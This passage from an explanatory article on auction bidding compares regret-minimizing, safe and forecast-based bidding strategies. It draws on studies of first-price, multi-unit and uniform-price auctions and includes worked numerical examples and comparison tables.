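If you value an item at v and know nothing about the rivals, that bid is v/2. The worst cases are at the two extremes:

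- The rivals bid nothing. You win at b but could have won for almost nothing, so you lose b.
- The highest rival bid is just above b. You get nothing but could have made almost v − b.

Setting b = v − b gives a bid of v/2. If you are confident that the highest rival bid will be at least L, the same argument gives a bid of (v + L)/2 and a largest loss of (v − L)/2. Neither bid depends on the number of rivals.

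This guarantee is weak because rivals who bid slightly more than half your value leave you with nothing, and the rule guarantees only that you couldn't have made more than v/2. To get better guarantees, Kasberger and Schlag ask the bidder to rule out any worst case that seems implausible, such as rivals who all bid the same amount, and then recalculate. Ruling out behaviour is easier than assigning probabilities to it. When they asked 27 auction experts how to choose a bid, only one suggested modelling the equilibrium.

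They tested their bids against the actual distribution of rival bids in a laboratory experiment and in timber auctions. The table gives the average loss as a percentage of the largest profit the bidder could have earned.

| | Laboratory | Timber auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Robust bids that assume some variation among rivals | 3.1% | 1% |
| Equilibrium bids, where they could be calculated | 4.2% | 1.2% |
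| Actual bidders | 10.5% | 6.6% |

Bids based on fewer assumptions did slightly worse overall. The timber results are less certain than the laboratory ones, because Kasberger and Schlag had to estimate the bidders' values from ascending auctions of similar lots.

The idea is hard to extend to a sequence because it requires a comparison with the best bid. If you lost the first item, you need to know how the rivals would have bid on the second had you won in order to work out what you would have made, and past bids don't show that.

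Two extensions avoid this problem. *Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions under Limited Information* (Kasberger and Woodward, 2025) covers auctions that sell several identical units at the same time. If each winner pays its own bids, a bidder who values two units at 10 and 9 should bid 5.33 and 3. The largest regret is then 8.33 whether the bidder wins no units, one or two. For example, a bidder who wins both units against rivals who bid nothing has paid 8.33 more than necessary.

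The other extension concerns repeated first-price auctions. *Prior-Independent Bidding Strategies for First-Price Auctions* (2025) studies a single auction, but its results also bound a bidder's regret over many auctions, compared with the best sequence of strategies in hindsight, without assumptions about how rivals behave. Neither extension covers a sale where winning one item changes what the next is worth.

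### Learning from repeated sales

If similar sales are repeated many times, a bidder can learn which of a set of cautious strategies works best. Golrezaei and Sahoo (2025), in *Learning Safe Strategies for Value Maximizing Buyers in Uniform Price Auctions*, develop a method for doing this in auctions of many identical units, such as emission permits, where every winner pays the same price per unit. Their bidder tries to win as much value as possible without paying more in any auction than the units it wins there are worth to it.

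A strategy is safe if it meets this condition whatever the rivals bid. Suppose three units are for sale and the bidder values them at 9, 5 and 1. If it bids 6 for each unit and the rivals' bids are 6.1, 5.9 and 5.9, it wins two units and pays 12 for a value of 14. If the 6.1 bid falls to 5.9, it wins all three and pays 18 for a value of 15, so a small change in one rival's bid turns a gain of 2 into a loss of 3.

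To be safe, a bid for the first Q units must not exceed their average value. The averages here are 9, 7 and 5. The bidder could therefore bid 5 for each of three units, 7 for each of two, or 9 for one and 5 for each of the other two. Since these bids depend only on the bidder's own valuation, the bidder just has to learn how to group the units.

The number of possible groupings grows quickly, but Golrezaei and Sahoo represent each one as a path through a network and update the weights of its links after every auction. If the bidder wants M units, each worth at most 1, and submits up to m different prices, its total value after T auctions is at most a constant times M√(m T log M) below that of the best safe strategy in hindsight. With 10 units and four prices, and ignoring the constant, this limit is about 3 per auction after 100 auctions and 0.3 after 10,000. No algorithm can guarantee a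 shortfall that grows more slowly than M√T.

The best safe strategy wins at least half as much value as the best strategy with the same number of prices that met the condition in every past auction, even if that strategy was not safe. In tests on data from the European Union's emission permit auctions of 2022 and 2023, the unsafe strategy could win only about 5% more when both used four or more prices. The data are partly synthetic because the researchers had to reconstruct individual bids.

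The method is less useful to a bidder who wants profit. Against three rival bids of 4.9, a bidder who makes the safe bid of 5 for each of three units wins them all but pays 15 for units worth 15. Asking for only one unit would have earned a profit of 4.1. In the model, the bidder also has the same valuation in every auction. That fits a company that needs new permits for each period, but not a collector whose first purchase reduces the value of the next.

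### Three criteria in one sale

Aiming for a certain profit, a small regret or a best response to a forecast can lead to very different bids for the same item. Suppose the seller offers two identical items in first-price rounds, and you want only one, worth 100 to you. You know that your rivals can spend at most 180 in total and that their highest bid on an item is at least 40. In past sales, that bid was equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60.

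**Certain profit.** You can bid 90, half the rivals' limit. If you win, you make 10. If you lose, the rivals have at most 90 left, so you can buy the second item for 90 or less and make at least 10.

**Smallest possible regret.** You bid 70 on the first item and, if you lose it, 70 on the second. If the rivals' bids don't depend on yours, you overpay by 30 when they bid 40, and you miss a profit of almost 30 when they bid just above 70 both times. Any other first bid makes one of these regrets larger.

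**Best response to the forecast.** On the second item, you bid 60, which is enough to win, for a profit of 40. Your option value for the first item is then 100 − 40 = 60. A bid of b wins the first item with probability (b − 40)/20, so you bid 50 to maximize (60 − b)(b − 40)/20. Your expected profit for the whole sale is 45.

| Highest rival bids on the two items | Profit from bidding 90 | Profit from bidding 70 | Profit from bidding 50, then 60 | Best possible profit |
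|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 45 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| 55 and 50 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 65 and 65 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 35 |
| 85 and 85 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Bidding on the forecast earns the most when rivals behave as they have in the past, but nothing if they bid only slightly more than before. The certain-profit bid always earns 10, even when 55 was possible. The regret-minimizing bid never earns more than 30 less than the best possible profit, but it can earn nothing.

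Knowing a tighter limit on the rivals' spending brings the bids closer together. If you knew they could spend at most 140, the certain-profit bid would be 70, the same as the bid that limits regret, and it would guarantee a profit of 30. If the limit were 100, the certain-profit bid would be 50, the same as the first bid against the forecast. The forecast bid moves towards 70 when past bids are less informative. If they had been spread evenly between 40 and 100, you would bid 62.5 on the first item and 70 on the second.
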